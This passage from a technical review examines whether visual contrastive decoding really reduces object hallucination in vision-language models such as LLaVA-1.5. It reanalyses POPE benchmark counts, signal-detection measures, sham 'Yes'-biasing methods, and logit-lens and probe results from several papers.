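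Zero is a reasonable answer if the noised picture no longer shows any uncut fruit, and a perceptual failure if it plainly does. The model hasn't invented an object in either case, so Yin and colleagues' main point holds for this answer. Showing the same noised pictures to people would show which case applies.

The falling count could also come from a prior. If the model's default answer is two, its answers at 100 and 300 steps could be drifting towards that default. Zero is harder to explain this way, because people rarely ask how many there are of something that is absent. But the model might usually answer "zero" when it can't interpret a picture. Asking the question without a picture would reveal the default.

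The falling counts could also be due to chance. The appendix reports one answer for each noise level and does not say whether the model used greedy decoding or sampling. Four different numbers in random order would strictly decrease one time in 24. That would be some evidence of a real trend if the picture had been chosen in advance, but the appendix presents it as an illustration, and anyone who tried a few dozen pictures could expect to find such a run by luck.

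One run is even weaker evidence that the model overlooks things *at random*. If which fruits it misses depends on the noise draw, a second draw at the same strength should hide different ones. If it depends on size and contrast, as the arithmetic above suggests for everything except borderline details, the second draw should hide mostly the same ones. Testing this requires repeated draws, and the appendix doesn't report any. The example does show that noise *can* make LLaVA-1.5 undercount without inventing anything, so not every error in a noisy pass is a hallucination, but it can't show how common such undercounts are.

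### Grounding failures and priors

Yin and colleagues also use the fruit example to support their broader claim that hallucinations often occur because the model fails to ground a concept, here "uncut", in the right part of the image, rather than because of strong priors.

"Uncut" is a plausible candidate for this kind of failure. To apply it, the model must find each fruit, check for a cut surface, and leave out the fruits that have one. Even if four is the wrong answer, the example does not show which step failed. The model may not have applied "uncut", may have missed a cut surface, or may have miscounted. It would have helped to also ask how many fruits there are in total and how many are cut. If the answers were four in total, one cut, and four uncut, the model has evidently not applied the word.

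The answers on the noisy images give weak evidence about whether the model ignored "uncut" from the start. If cut surfaces are small details, noise should hide them before it hides whole fruits. A model that had been leaving out the cut fruits would then start to include them, so its count would rise before it fell. The count did not rise at any of the three noise levels tested. That fits a model that had ignored "uncut", but it fits equally well if the cut surfaces were large, like the face of a halved melon, or if the rise came between the tested levels.

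A prior can also cause a grounding failure. For example, a prior that fruit is whole may cause a model to miss a cut surface, so calling an error a grounding failure does not rule out a prior as its cause.

Recent experiments on other tasks show that priors do cause many errors. In the CounterCount tests, when a picture showed an object with an unusual number of parts, most wrong answers gave the usual number, even though the picture was clear. The models that Lan and colleagues tested still answered "Yes" about many objects hidden behind a black box, and they could not have misread the object's pixels because the box covered them.

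Neither result rules out frequent grounding failures. CounterCount chose subjects with a strong usual number, which a bowl of fruit lacks, and Lan and colleagues deliberately removed the evidence. Both set-ups make priors unusually likely to affect the answers. Supporting the claim would require a count of ordinary hallucinations on clean images, sorted by cause, for example through the comparison with image-only and text-only models that Rohrbach and colleagues used. Yin and colleagues offer no such count, so their only support for "often" is the one example.

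*Beyond Blind Noising*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, takes a more moderate position. It argues that noise both triggers hallucinations and destroys useful visual information, and that VCD penalizes the two effects together, removing real content along with invented content. The first claim is more credible than the claim that noised images never induce hallucinations, because the banana and fruit examples turned out so differently.

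The second half needs a qualification, because VCD's contrastive adjustment raises a word's score when the word loses support in the noisy pass. If noise hides a small cup, for example, the logit for "cup" falls in that pass and its adjusted score rises. Words for large, obvious things that stay visible under the noise are at a disadvantage, since their logits barely change. VCD therefore favours words that depend on fine detail over words that depend on coarse shapes, whether or not the model has read that detail correctly.

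## Yes-or-no questions: what the noisy image makes a model say

Unlike a single counting question, POPE can show how often noise makes a model overlook things and how often it makes a model invent them, because it has thousands of questions with known answers and its two kinds of error are easy to tell apart. Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the noised images on their own, with no subtraction, and recorded its answers under greedy decoding.

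They report this test for the random MSCOCO questions and the adversarial GQA questions. In the adversarial questions, the absent objects are ones expected in the scene, so a language prior should cause the most errors there.

### Noise adds misses

Yin and colleagues give the accuracy and the yes-rate of each pass, which together determine both kinds of error. Each set has 3,000 questions, and the object is present in 1,500 of them, so the number of false yeses is

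F = 1,500 × (0.5 + yes-rate − accuracy)

For the noisy pass on MSCOCO, F is 1,500 × (0.5 + 0.282 − 0.767), or 22.5. The model answered "Yes" 846 times, so it affirmed 823.5 of the present objects (hits) and denied 676.5 (misses). The published percentages have one decimal place, so each count is uncertain by about 1.5. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Questions | Pass | Accuracy | Yes-rate | False yeses | Misses |
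|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Clean | 87.1% | 39.2% | 31 | 356 |
| MSCOCO, random | Noisy | 76.7% | 28.2% | 22 | 676 |
| MSCOCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 117 | 225 |
| GQA, adversarial | Clean | 80.9% | 54.0% | 346 | 226 |
| GQA, adversarial | Noisy | 71.5% | 41.3% | 297 | 558 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 530 | 130 |

Noise made LLaVA-1.5 less accurate on both sets, entirely because it missed more objects that were in the images. It gave fewer false yeses. Leng and colleagues define object hallucination as output that includes objects not in the image, which covers a false yes but not a miss. By that definition, the model hallucinated no more on the noised images than on the clean ones, and probably less.

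The drop from 31 to 22 is small enough to be chance. The drop from 346 to 297 is less likely to be, since it is about twice the size that chance alone would typically produce. But the prior reading predicts a rise, especially on the adversarial questions, and neither set has one.

These totals could, however, hide changes in both directions. For example, noise might have created 50 new false yeses on GQA while removing 100 old ones. Comparing the two passes question by question would show whether this happened, and whether any new false yeses concern the objects most expected in the scene. So the figures rule out an overall increase in hallucination for this model, but noise may still have induced some hallucinations.

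One number in the same table is unusable. Yin and colleagues also tested self-introspective decoding, a related method whose second pass keeps only a small set of image tokens that the model pays little attention to. They report 79.0% accuracy and a yes-rate of 23.6% for that pass on the random MSCOCO questions. Even if every "Yes" were right, accuracy could not exceed 73.6% (23.6% from those answers plus 50% from denying every absent object). The formula above gives −81 false yeses. An earlier version of the paper has the same two figures, with correctly calculated differences from the clean pass, so the error predates the final layout. The noisy-pass figures for VCD are all possible.

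### Why subtracting a "No" produces a "Yes"

With α = 1, VCD raises the "Yes" logit relative to "No" by as much as the noise lowered it. If "No" leads by 1 logit with the clean image and by 3 with the noisy one, VCD puts "Yes" ahead by 1, whether or not the object is in the picture.

The table shows that VCD removed a net 131 misses and added a net 86 false yeses on the random MSCOCO questions, so accuracy rose. On the adversarial GQA questions, it removed 96 misses and added 183 false yeses, so accuracy fell.

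The VCD paper contains nearly the same result. In an appendix, Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on the random POPE questions with several ways of choosing words, including greedy decoding. VCD raised accuracy from 87.10% to 88.49%. Precision fell from 97.33% to 91.78%, and recall rose from 76.29% to 84.56%. Recall gives the hits, about 1,144 without VCD and 1,268 with it. Since precision is hits divided by all "Yes" answers,

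F = hits × (1 / precision − 1)

which gives about 31 false yeses without VCD and 114 with it. Misses fell from about 356 to 232. The two teams draw opposite conclusions about VCD, but their measurements agree to within a few questions. Leng and colleagues cite the results of this test as evidence that VCD mitigates hallucination under every sampling strategy. With greedy decoding, it more than tripled the number of hallucinated objects.

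This happened for other models too. Yin and colleagues ran greedy VCD on all three MSCOCO sets with LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL. False yeses rose in all nine cases, while accuracy rose in seven.

A push toward "Yes" helps a model that answers "Yes" too rarely. *SDCD* (2026), which covers a contrastive method that scrambles the structure of the image, reports an extreme case of such a model, with 98.37% precision and 64.53% recall on the random MSCOCO questions. If the set has the usual 3,000 questions, that is about 16 wrong "Yes" answers and 532 wrong "No" answers. Almost any reasonable way of getting this model to answer "Yes" more often would raise its accuracy.

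Moving a model's yes-rate closer to the correct 50% does not always make it more accurate. Yin and colleagues attribute VCD's gains and losses to this shift, arguing that VCD helps when a model answers "Yes" too rarely because it pushes the yes-rate toward 50%. But in their own appendix, VCD moved LLaVA-1.5-13B's yes-rate on the random GQA questions from 45.1% to 49.7%, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.1%. The miss rate dropped by 3.2 points, but the false-yes rate rose by 6.0.

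More exactly, VCD raises accuracy when more than half of the answers it changes from "No" to "Yes" were wrong (ignoring the few it changes the other way). That share depends on which questions lie close to the threshold. About 60% of the net changes were corrections on MSCOCO, but only about 34% were on the adversarial GQA questions. Greedy VCD lowered the accuracy of both LLaVA models on every GQA and A-OKVQA set (12 cases), including some where the model answered "Yes" too rarely on the clean image.

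### Sensitivity and willingness to say "Yes"

VCD might change how well the model tells present objects from absent ones, or it might only make the model more likely to say "Yes". Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates these two effects. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013) describe its yes-or-no form in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*. On each trial, the observer has noisy evidence, which is higher on average when the stimulus is present, and answers "Yes" if the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms, even if the observer sees no better than before.

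Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence on the two kinds of trial, measured in units of its spread:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-yes rate)

The function z converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(2%) is about −2. A vision-language model's evidence would be something like the lead of "Yes" over "No" in logits, with a threshold at zero. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which applies the same measure to yes-or-no questions about animals, classes a d′ of 2 as strong and a d′ of 3 as near the ceiling. It measures willingness by

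c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-yes rate)]

where a positive c means that the model is reluctant to say "Yes".

For Leng and colleagues' greedy results, the calculation is:

| Decoding | Hit rate | False-yes rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| Greedy with VCD | 84.6% | 7.6% | 2.45 | 0.21 |

Accuracy rose because the model answered yes more readily. Its sensitivity, if anything, declined. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a model with a d′ of 2.75 could reach about 91.5% accuracy on balanced questions just by using the best threshold, whereas VCD reached 88.5%. On the adversarial GQA questions, the figures from Yin and colleagues give a d′ of 1.77 without VCD and 1.74 with it, practically no change.

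The fall in d′ from 2.75 to 2.45 depends on the formula's assumptions that the evidence follows a bell curve for both present and absent objects, and that both curves have the same width. The evidence for present objects may well vary more, since they range from a sofa that fills the frame to a half-hidden cup. If their curve were twice as wide, moving the threshold would produce both rows of the table with no loss of sensitivity. This is plausible, since *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found ratios of the narrower to the wider curve between 0.52 and 0.84 in language models, and the VCD results would need a ratio of 0.50. The clean false-yes rate also rests on only 31 answers, and six more or fewer would move d′ by about 0.08. So these results don't show that VCD damages the model's discrimination, but they give no sign that it improves it.

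A hallucination can therefore come from poor discrimination or from a threshold for answering yes that is too low. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) similarly lists a failure of the response criterion among the possible causes of hallucination. VCD is meant to improve discrimination, but on POPE it lowered the threshold of models whose threshold was too high.

In the noisy pass, d′ fell from 2.75 to 2.29 on MSCOCO and from 1.77 to 1.17 on GQA, as one would expect when details disappear. Sridharan and colleagues place the criterion by the false-alarm rate alone, and by that standard the model became hardly more reluctant to say "Yes" about damaged pictures. The z of the false-yes rate changed by only 0.14 on MSCOCO and 0.11 on GQA, while the z of the hit rate changed by 0.59 and 0.71. This supports Yin and colleagues' explanation that the model fails to detect the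 object.

But the answers show only whether the model favoured "Yes" or "No", not by how much. When an object is absent, noise may widen a narrow preference for "No", which leaves the count of false yeses unchanged but makes VCD raise "Yes" by more. This must have happened on at least 86 of the MSCOCO questions, because VCD turned at least that many correct "No" answers into false yeses, and it could do so only where the noise had weakened "Yes". The weaker defence of VCD requires noise to weaken "Yes" more when the object is present than when it is absent, and measuring that difference requires the logits.

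### Two sham methods

If VCD's gains on POPE come from making the model answer "Yes" more often, other methods that do the same should produce similar gains. Yin and colleagues built two such methods, neither of which uses a noised image or addresses hallucination.

Prompt-based adjustment adds a sentence to the question that encourages "Yes". The paper words it as "Whenever possible, please select Yes" in one place and "Answer Yes if possible" in another. Output-layer modification changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differ by less than a set margin. The paper does not give the margin, but Bendre and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, used 0.5, the value in the original code. With that margin, if "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, the model answers "Yes" whenever the probability of "Yes" is above 25%, which is the same as adding 1.1 to its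 logit. This rule never changes a "Yes" to a "No", so it cannot remove any hallucinations.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO with greedy decoding. Where a cell has three numbers, they are the results for the random, popular and adversarial questions, in that order.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | False yeses | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 / 85.8 / 83.6 | 31 / 69 / 135 | 356 |
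| VCD | 88.6 / 86.2 / 81.9 | 117 / 189 / 318 | 225 |
| "Yes" prompt | 87.6 / 86.2 / 83.7 | 39 / 81 / 154 | 333 |
| Forced "Yes" | 89.6 / 87.3 / 83.6 | 69 / 138 / 248 | 243 |

The recovered counts give the same number of misses for all three sets, apart from rounding. This is a useful check on the counts, because the sets differ only in which absent objects they ask about, so the misses should match.

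Forcing "Yes" on close calls beat VCD on all three MSCOCO sets for LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL. The prompt was less consistent. It did little for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 86.7% to 90.2% on the random questions, where VCD reached 89.2%. For Qwen-VL, it scored slightly below VCD on all three sets.

Where VCD failed, forcing "Yes" usually failed as well. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 80.9% with greedy decoding, 78.0% with VCD, 80.5% with the prompt and 76.4% with forced "Yes" answers, as expected if all three methods push the model toward "Yes", some more strongly than others.

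The result undermines the usual inference that a better POPE score means less hallucination, since a rule that cannot remove hallucinations gets an even better score. But a similar score does not prove that VCD works the same way as a sham, because two methods can correct the same number of errors on different questions.

Forcing "Yes" is also a good yardstick for discrimination, because it moves the threshold along the model's own scores and assumes nothing about bell curves. On the random A-OKVQA questions, it left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a false-yes rate of 12.3% and a miss rate of 9.7%. VCD was worse on both, at 15.2% and 11.2%. The random GQA questions gave the same ranking. On the popular GQA questions, VCD had somewhat more misses (8.4% against 7.7%) but far fewer false yeses (26.6% against 32.7%), so it may have made the better trade there. A margin tuned for each set would give a fairer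 comparison than one fixed margin. (Bendre and colleagues later compared VCD with the best constant shift.)

In the first version of their study, Bendre and colleagues confirmed the one-way shift toward "Yes" and the success of the sham methods. They used the two LLaVA-1.5 models and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the effect is not limited to models from 2023.

### The same model with a different starting point

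VCD's benefit depends on how often the model already answers "Yes", so it can disappear when an experiment changes that rate. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, also tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, using the question lists from the VCD repository. With greedy decoding on clean images, the model answered "Yes" to between 50% and 77% of the questions, depending on the set. On the random MSCOCO questions, its yes-rate was 49.6%, ten points above Yin and colleagues' figure. A difference in prompt wording might explain the gap, since the "Yes" prompt alone moved LLaVA-1.5-13B by 7 to 10 points on MSCOCO.

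When there was no excess of "No" answers to correct, VCD lowered accuracy on all nine sets. On the random MSCOCO questions, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 84.8%. False yeses rose from about 154 to 275, but misses also rose, from 165 to 180, which a push toward "Yes" alone can't explain. The experiments set the sampling temperature to 1, so if VCD's answers were sampled while the baseline's were greedy, sampling would account for some of the loss, and the comparison would overstate the harm the subtraction does. The comparison still shows that the excess of "No" answers behind VCD's gains isn't a fixed property of LLaVA-1.5.

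Liu and colleagues measured the language prior more directly by also asking the GQA questions with no image, and the model leaned toward "Yes". If noise made the model rely on this prior, its answers on noised images should move toward its answers without an image. In the test by Yin and colleagues, they moved the other way, with the yes-rate on the adversarial GQA questions falling from 54.0% to 41.3%. The two teams' set-ups evidently differ, so a single experiment with clean, noised and missing images would be more convincing. But the results suggest that adding noise to an image has a different effect from removing it. The model appears to treat a noised image as one that doesn't contain the object.

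Not every model reacts this way: InstructBLIP, as Lee and colleagues found, leans toward "Yes" when the image is noisy.

### When "No" is not an option

The prompts may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 2023 evidence that noise brings out common objects and usual colours. The banana prompt presupposed a banana, whereas POPE always lets the model answer "No". A model asked to describe a picture is also expected to name something, and with little visual evidence, it is most likely to name things that such pictures usually contain.

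Leng and colleagues' bar charts of hallucinated tables, cups and people would fit this explanation if their prompt, which they don't state, asked for descriptions. The same loss of detail could then cause a model to miss objects on POPE and invent them in captions. Noise would lead to hallucinations in some open-ended answers, as Leng and colleagues claim, but they would be wrong to assume that it does the same in yes-or-no answers, which supply most of their evidence that VCD works.

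A third format lets the model say it cannot tell. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked each of nine models to name the dishes in 2,424 photographs. With plain VCD, the models abstained 3 times in 21,816 answers. The prompt didn't invite them to abstain, so the subtraction isn't the main reason for the low count. On a sample of photographs, the plausibility constraint always discarded the first token of an abstention before the subtraction could affect it.

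The subtraction matters once the prompt invites abstention. The invitation usually has a stronger effect on the noisy pass than on the clean one, because the model is already less certain with the noisy image. Suppose it raises "unknown" relative to a dish name by 2 logits in the clean pass and by 3 in the noisy pass. VCD doubles the first effect and subtracts the second, so the invitation ends up raising "unknown" by only 1 logit. Zhang and colleagues found that VCD turned justified abstentions into wrong answers in this way. In one case, the model should have abstained on a photograph of beef carpaccio, but VCD made it answer "toast".

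## A 2026 test inside the network: does the adjustment track hallucination?

In a July 2026 paper, Bendre and colleagues recorded the logits behind the model's yes-or-no answers to measure how much the subtraction shifts each one. They start from the premise that a method for correcting hallucinations must treat a hallucinated "Yes" differently from a correct one. If VCD shifts both equally, it isn't targeting hallucinations, even if the benchmark score improves.

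The test used LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and α = 1. It covered 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images, 3,000 each from the random, popular and adversarial sets. On the clean images, the model answered "Yes" 3,710 times. Of these answers, 3,453 were correct and 257 were hallucinations. The model also missed 1,047 objects that were present.

### Reading an answer before it is finished

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the output head converts the hidden state into logits. The *logit lens* applies the output head to the hidden state after an intermediate layer, to see which word would score highest if the model stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, with the caveat that it shows only some of what is going on.

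Bendre and colleagues used the lens to calculate two quantities at every layer:

lead = "Yes" logit − "No" logit

shift = lead in the clean pass − lead in the noisy pass

VCD adds the last layer's shift to the clean lead, so a positive shift there pushes the answer towards "Yes" and a negative one towards "No".

They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. One probe predicts whether the object in the question is in the image. If it predicts well, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it. The probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a random question about a present object above a random question about an absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

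By layer 8, the probe could detect whether an object was present with an AUC of 0.958. By layer 12, another probe could predict which absent objects the model would wrongly say were present, with an AUC of 0.970. Up to that point, VCD's shift on the hallucinated answers averaged only 0.19 logits. The shift rose to +17.88 at layer 19, but later layers reversed most of it, leaving +3.32 at the output. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast appears after the network has already determined the answer.

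The peak at layer 19 deserves little weight. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens can systematically favour some words over others at intermediate layers, partly because those layers may represent information differently from the last one. Bendre and colleagues also concede that the timing isn't decisive, since what a late layer adds still reaches the output and may draw on what earlier layers computed. These problems disappear at the last layer, because the lens and the model's own output are the same calculation there. The main results all come from that layer, where the sign of the lead matched the recorded answer on 8,998 of the 9,000 questions.

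### The push on true and false yeses

The central test uses only the 3,710 questions that the model answered "Yes" on the clean image. Bendre and colleagues ranked them by how far VCD pushed each answer towards "No". A selective method would put the hallucinations at the top. The AUC here is the chance that a random hallucination ranks above a random correct "Yes". For VCD it was 0.523 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.55), about what a random order would give.

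The direction of the shift is a bigger problem for VCD than the ranking. The average shift was +3.32 on the hallucinations and +3.60 on the correct answers, and VCD moved 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". Greedy VCD can remove a false "Yes" only if the shift is negative and larger in magnitude than the clean lead, so it removed at most nine of the 257 hallucinations.

On the prior reading, noise should have strengthened "Yes" on these questions, but it reduced the lead of "Yes" in almost every case. The hallucinations must have depended at least partly on detail in the image, such as a misread shape, and weakened when the noise covered it. This matches noisy pass B in the invented surfboard example, where the subtraction strengthens the mistake. A prior may still have helped cause the misreading, but an answer that came from the prior alone should have survived the noise.

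### Two contrasts that do not use noise

Bendre and colleagues ran the same test on two related methods. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which changes the prompt instead of the image. In the second pass, the prompt gives the model a misleading role, such as "You are a confused object detector". This is supposed to make the model less certain how the image and text fit together, so that it relies more on common objects and familiar combinations. Wang and colleagues designed ICD for models like InstructBLIP, whose connecting network also reads the instruction. LLaVA-1.5's connecting network doesn't read the instruction, so a weak result on that model may not carry over to the models ICD was built for.

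*Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, SID, that changes neither the image nor the prompt. Its second pass runs normally through the first few layers, then keeps only the image tokens that have received the least attention (the bottom tenth for LLaVA-1.5). If the question is about a cup in the foreground, these are mostly patches of background. This is meant to leave the model enough context to make mistakes that fit the scene, rather than the "aimless" ones that Huo and colleagues attribute to cruder damage.

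| Method | Average shift, hallucinated "Yes" | Average shift, correct "Yes" | Hallucinations pushed towards "Yes" | Selectivity (AUC) | Presence readable in second pass (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 0.523 | 0.777 |
| ICD | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 0.639 | 0.940 |
| SID | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 0.691 | 0.799 |

ICD pushes hallucinations towards "No" on average, but only by 0.17 logits, while the median lead among the "Yes" answers is 3.16. SID is the most selective of the three, adding 1.5 logits more to a correct "Yes" than to a hallucinated one, but it still pushes most hallucinations towards "Yes".

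Bendre and colleagues dismiss even SID's selectivity as too weak to be useful, because hallucination status explains under 3% of the variation in its shift. This is a little unfair, because only 7% of the "Yes" answers are hallucinations, and such a small group can't explain much of the variation. If the shifts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.691 corresponds to about 3% of the variation, and an excellent AUC of 0.885 to only about 16%. The sign of the shift is a better argument against SID.

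Results also conflict, for unexplained reasons, on what SID's second pass does. In the preprint, *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 scored 55.3% accuracy and 66.1% F1 on the random questions when it kept only the 100 least-attended of its 576 image tokens. These scores imply that it answered "Yes" about 82% of the time. Subtracting such a pass should push answers towards "No", which fits the preprint's results for the full method with greedy decoding, where false yeses on the adversarial questions fell from about 29% of the absent objects to 12%. Bendre and colleagues found a push towards "Yes" and *more* false yeses. Their clean model answered "Yes" to 41% of the questions overall, while the preprint's answered "Yes" to about 58% of the adversarial questions, so the set-ups clearly differ. The SID figures in the table may not hold for other set-ups.

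### Could the test have missed an effect?

An AUC near 0.5 can mean that a shift is not selective or that the test is not sensitive enough to detect selectivity. To check, Bendre and colleagues used the presence probe to build an artificial shift that is selective by design. It pushes harder towards "No" when the probe assigns a lower probability to the object being present. The test gave an AUC of 0.885 for this shift.

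They then mixed small amounts of a selective shift into VCD's real one. The test detected it once it reached 0.15 logits, a twenty-fourth of the average size of VCD's shift (3.64 logits). VCD could therefore have a very slight selectivity that the test missed. The two averages differ by 0.28 logits in the right direction, but that is of little use when VCD pushes the hallucinations more than 3 logits in the wrong direction.

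Errors in POPE's labels could also hide selectivity. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the MSCOCO images. They found that the object was visible in the image for 1.7% of the questions with the official answer "No", often as a small figure in the background, and absent for 9.3% of those with the official answer "Yes". They set aside a further 4.3% and 13.8% as ambiguous. Some of the 257 answers scored as hallucinations are therefore probably correct, and some of the 3,453 scored as correct are probably hallucinations.

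Mixing two groups in this way pulls the AUC towards 0.5 by a predictable amount. If a share *a* of the hallucinations and a share *b* of the correct answers carry the wrong label, and the mislabelled cases behave like the group they really belong to, then

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

In the worst case, the model answered "Yes" to every mislabelled question. That would put about 77 wrong labels among the 257 and about 419 among the 3,453, so *a* would be 0.30 and *b* would be 0.12. VCD's true AUC would then be about 0.54, and the top of its interval about 0.59. Clear label errors alone therefore can't make a strongly selective method look this weak, though ambiguous questions could obscure the result further.

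Repeated questions are a more serious problem for the probes. The three POPE sets share their "Yes" questions, as Neuhaus and Hein confirm, so the 3,453 correct answers are almost certainly 1,151 answers counted three times. Bendre and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole images, which accounts for the repetition. But they trained each probe on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, and they don't mention keeping copies of a question together. If they split the questions at random, about 96% of the "Yes" questions in any test portion had an identical copy in the training portion.

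A probe can do well on such questions just by recognizing them, so the 0.958 for presence and the 0.885 for the artificial shift may both be too high. The copies can't have inflated VCD's 0.523, because it involves no probe.

### One constant for every question

The second control removes the image from the adjustment. Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's shift with a single fixed number, which they added to the lead of "Yes" on every question. This can improve accuracy only by moving the threshold, as can forcing "Yes" on close calls.

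The best constant was +0.84, which means answering "Yes" whenever its probability exceeds about 30%. The table gives the results, with error counts calculated from the published accuracies and yes-rates. The counts for the three contrastive methods could be off by two or three.

| Decoding | Accuracy | False yeses | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.49% | 257 | 1,047 |
| VCD | 85.04% | 592 | 754 |
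| ICD | 85.04% | 223 | 1,123 |
| SID | 85.89% | 378 | 891 |
| Constant of +1.23 (VCD's average shift) | 86.48% | not reported | not reported |
| Constant of +0.84 (the best) | 86.86% | not reported | not reported |

VCD more than doubled the number of hallucinations. It removed a net 293 misses and added a net 335 false yeses, so accuracy fell slightly. Yin and colleagues found the same one-way shift in their yes-rates. ICD moved the threshold the other way, producing 38 fewer hallucinations than the 261 in its own greedy run, but 76 more misses.

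The best constant had an advantage, because Bendre and colleagues chose it on the same questions they used to score it. That advantage should be small, since they tuned only one number on 9,000 questions. The constant of +1.23 is a fairer comparison because it is the average of VCD's own shifts over all the questions and was not tuned for accuracy. Using this constant for every question gave about 130 more correct answers than using the separate shifts that VCD computes by comparing the two images.

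SID also did about half a point worse than its own average. ICD did 0.11 points better than its average, a difference of about ten questions.

### Why nearly every hallucination moves the wrong way

The 96.5% figure is less surprising than it looks because the test includes only questions where "Yes" led on the clean image. Suppose noise did nothing but halve every lead. Every "Yes" in the test, true or false, would then get a positive shift, and every "No" outside it would get a negative one. All the hallucinations would move further towards "Yes", but VCD would not change any answers.

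The averages suggest that something like this happened. The shift averaged +1.23 over all 9,000 questions but about +3.58 over the "Yes" answers, so it must have averaged about −0.42 over the 5,290 "No" answers. On average, noise weakened "Yes" where it had been ahead and strengthened it slightly where it had been behind. The pull towards zero was uneven, however. The average drop on the "Yes" answers exceeded their median lead of 3.16, so noise typically wiped out the lead or came close.

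This matters for the weaker defence of VCD, which requires noise to weaken "Yes" more when the object is present than when it is absent. Bendre and colleagues don't report that comparison for all questions, but their averages allow a rough estimate. If misses and correct "No" answers had the same average shift, noise lowered the lead of "Yes" by about 2.7 logits for present objects and raised it by about 0.2 for absent ones. The condition would then hold comfortably across the whole benchmark but only barely among the "Yes" answers, where the gap is 0.28. Most of the overall gap would come from questions that the model already answers correctly, where a larger lead doesn't change the answer.

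So the selection doesn't weaken the case against VCD, since the false yeses in the test are the answers that a correction has to reverse. But it does limit any general conclusion about noise. If noise creates new hallucinations, they would appear among the 4,243 absent objects that the model correctly denied on the clean images, and the test leaves those out.

### How much evidence survives the noise

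The result that bears most directly on lost evidence is the presence probe's score in the noisy pass, which was 0.777. The noised image still allowed a fair guess at whether the object was there. For comparison, ICD's second pass, which sees the intact image, scored 0.940. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between present and absent objects is

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

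which gives 2.2 for the intact image and 1.1 for the noised one. By this measure, noise removed about half of the separation. Bendre and colleagues write that every second pass encodes presence "almost as well" as the clean one, which is true of ICD but not of VCD.

The 0.777 needs a baseline. The probe reads a hidden state that contains the question as well as the image, and the object's name gives some information about the answer. In the random set, for instance, a person is more likely to be present than a toaster. A probe trained on the questions with a blank image would show how much of the 0.777 comes from the words alone, but Bendre and colleagues don't report one. They also don't give the number of noise steps or make clear whether they retrained the probe on noised images. A probe trained only on clean images might miss information that was still there, in which case 0.777 would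 be too low.

Another team's results suggest that the damage can be milder. The preprint of *Self-Introspective Decoding* includes a test of LLaVA-1.5 on noised images with no subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.0% on the random questions and from 79.3% to 78.9% on the adversarial ones. The accuracy and F1 scores on the adversarial questions imply that misses rose from about 12% to 17% while false yeses fell from about 29% to 26%. That is a much smaller effect than Yin and colleagues measured, but in the same direction: the model overlooked more and invented less. (On captions, the same noise did increase the number of invented objects.)

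Bendre and colleagues argue that VCD isn't selective because both passes still contain information about presence, so the subtraction largely cancels it. This can only be part of the explanation, because if noise removes half of the evidence, the difference between the passes should still contain that half. The explanation also fits the three methods badly. ICD's second pass retains the most information about presence, so its subtraction should cancel the most, but its shift is more selective than VCD's. SID's second pass retains slightly more than VCD's, and its shift is the most selective of the three.

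A simpler explanation is that a false "Yes" depends on visible detail in much the same way as a true one, so noise weakens both by about the same amount.

The test therefore shows that VCD's adjustment isn't specific to hallucinations, but it is weaker evidence that noise *hides* things. The lost-evidence reading predicts the drop in support for "Yes", which is hard to reconcile with a prior that grows stronger. But a model might also lean towards "No" whenever an image looks damaged, even if the object is still clearly visible. That lean can't explain the whole result, because it would also have lowered support for "Yes" on the questions the model already answered "No", where support rose slightly on average. It could still explain part of the drop, and hidden states from a single noise level aren't enough to determine how much.

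These results come from one model, released in 2023, and one benchmark. Bendre and colleagues say they kept the scope narrow because of the resources needed to store every layer's hidden state for both passes. InstructBLIP would be the most informative model to add, because it leans towards "Yes" on noised images and VCD lowered its false yeses in the original experiments. Its average shift on hallucinations may well be negative. If the shift were equally negative on correct answers, a constant could replace VCD for InstructBLIP too. If it were clearly more negative on hallucinations, InstructBLIP would be the first model in which the noisy pass works as Leng and colleagues intended.

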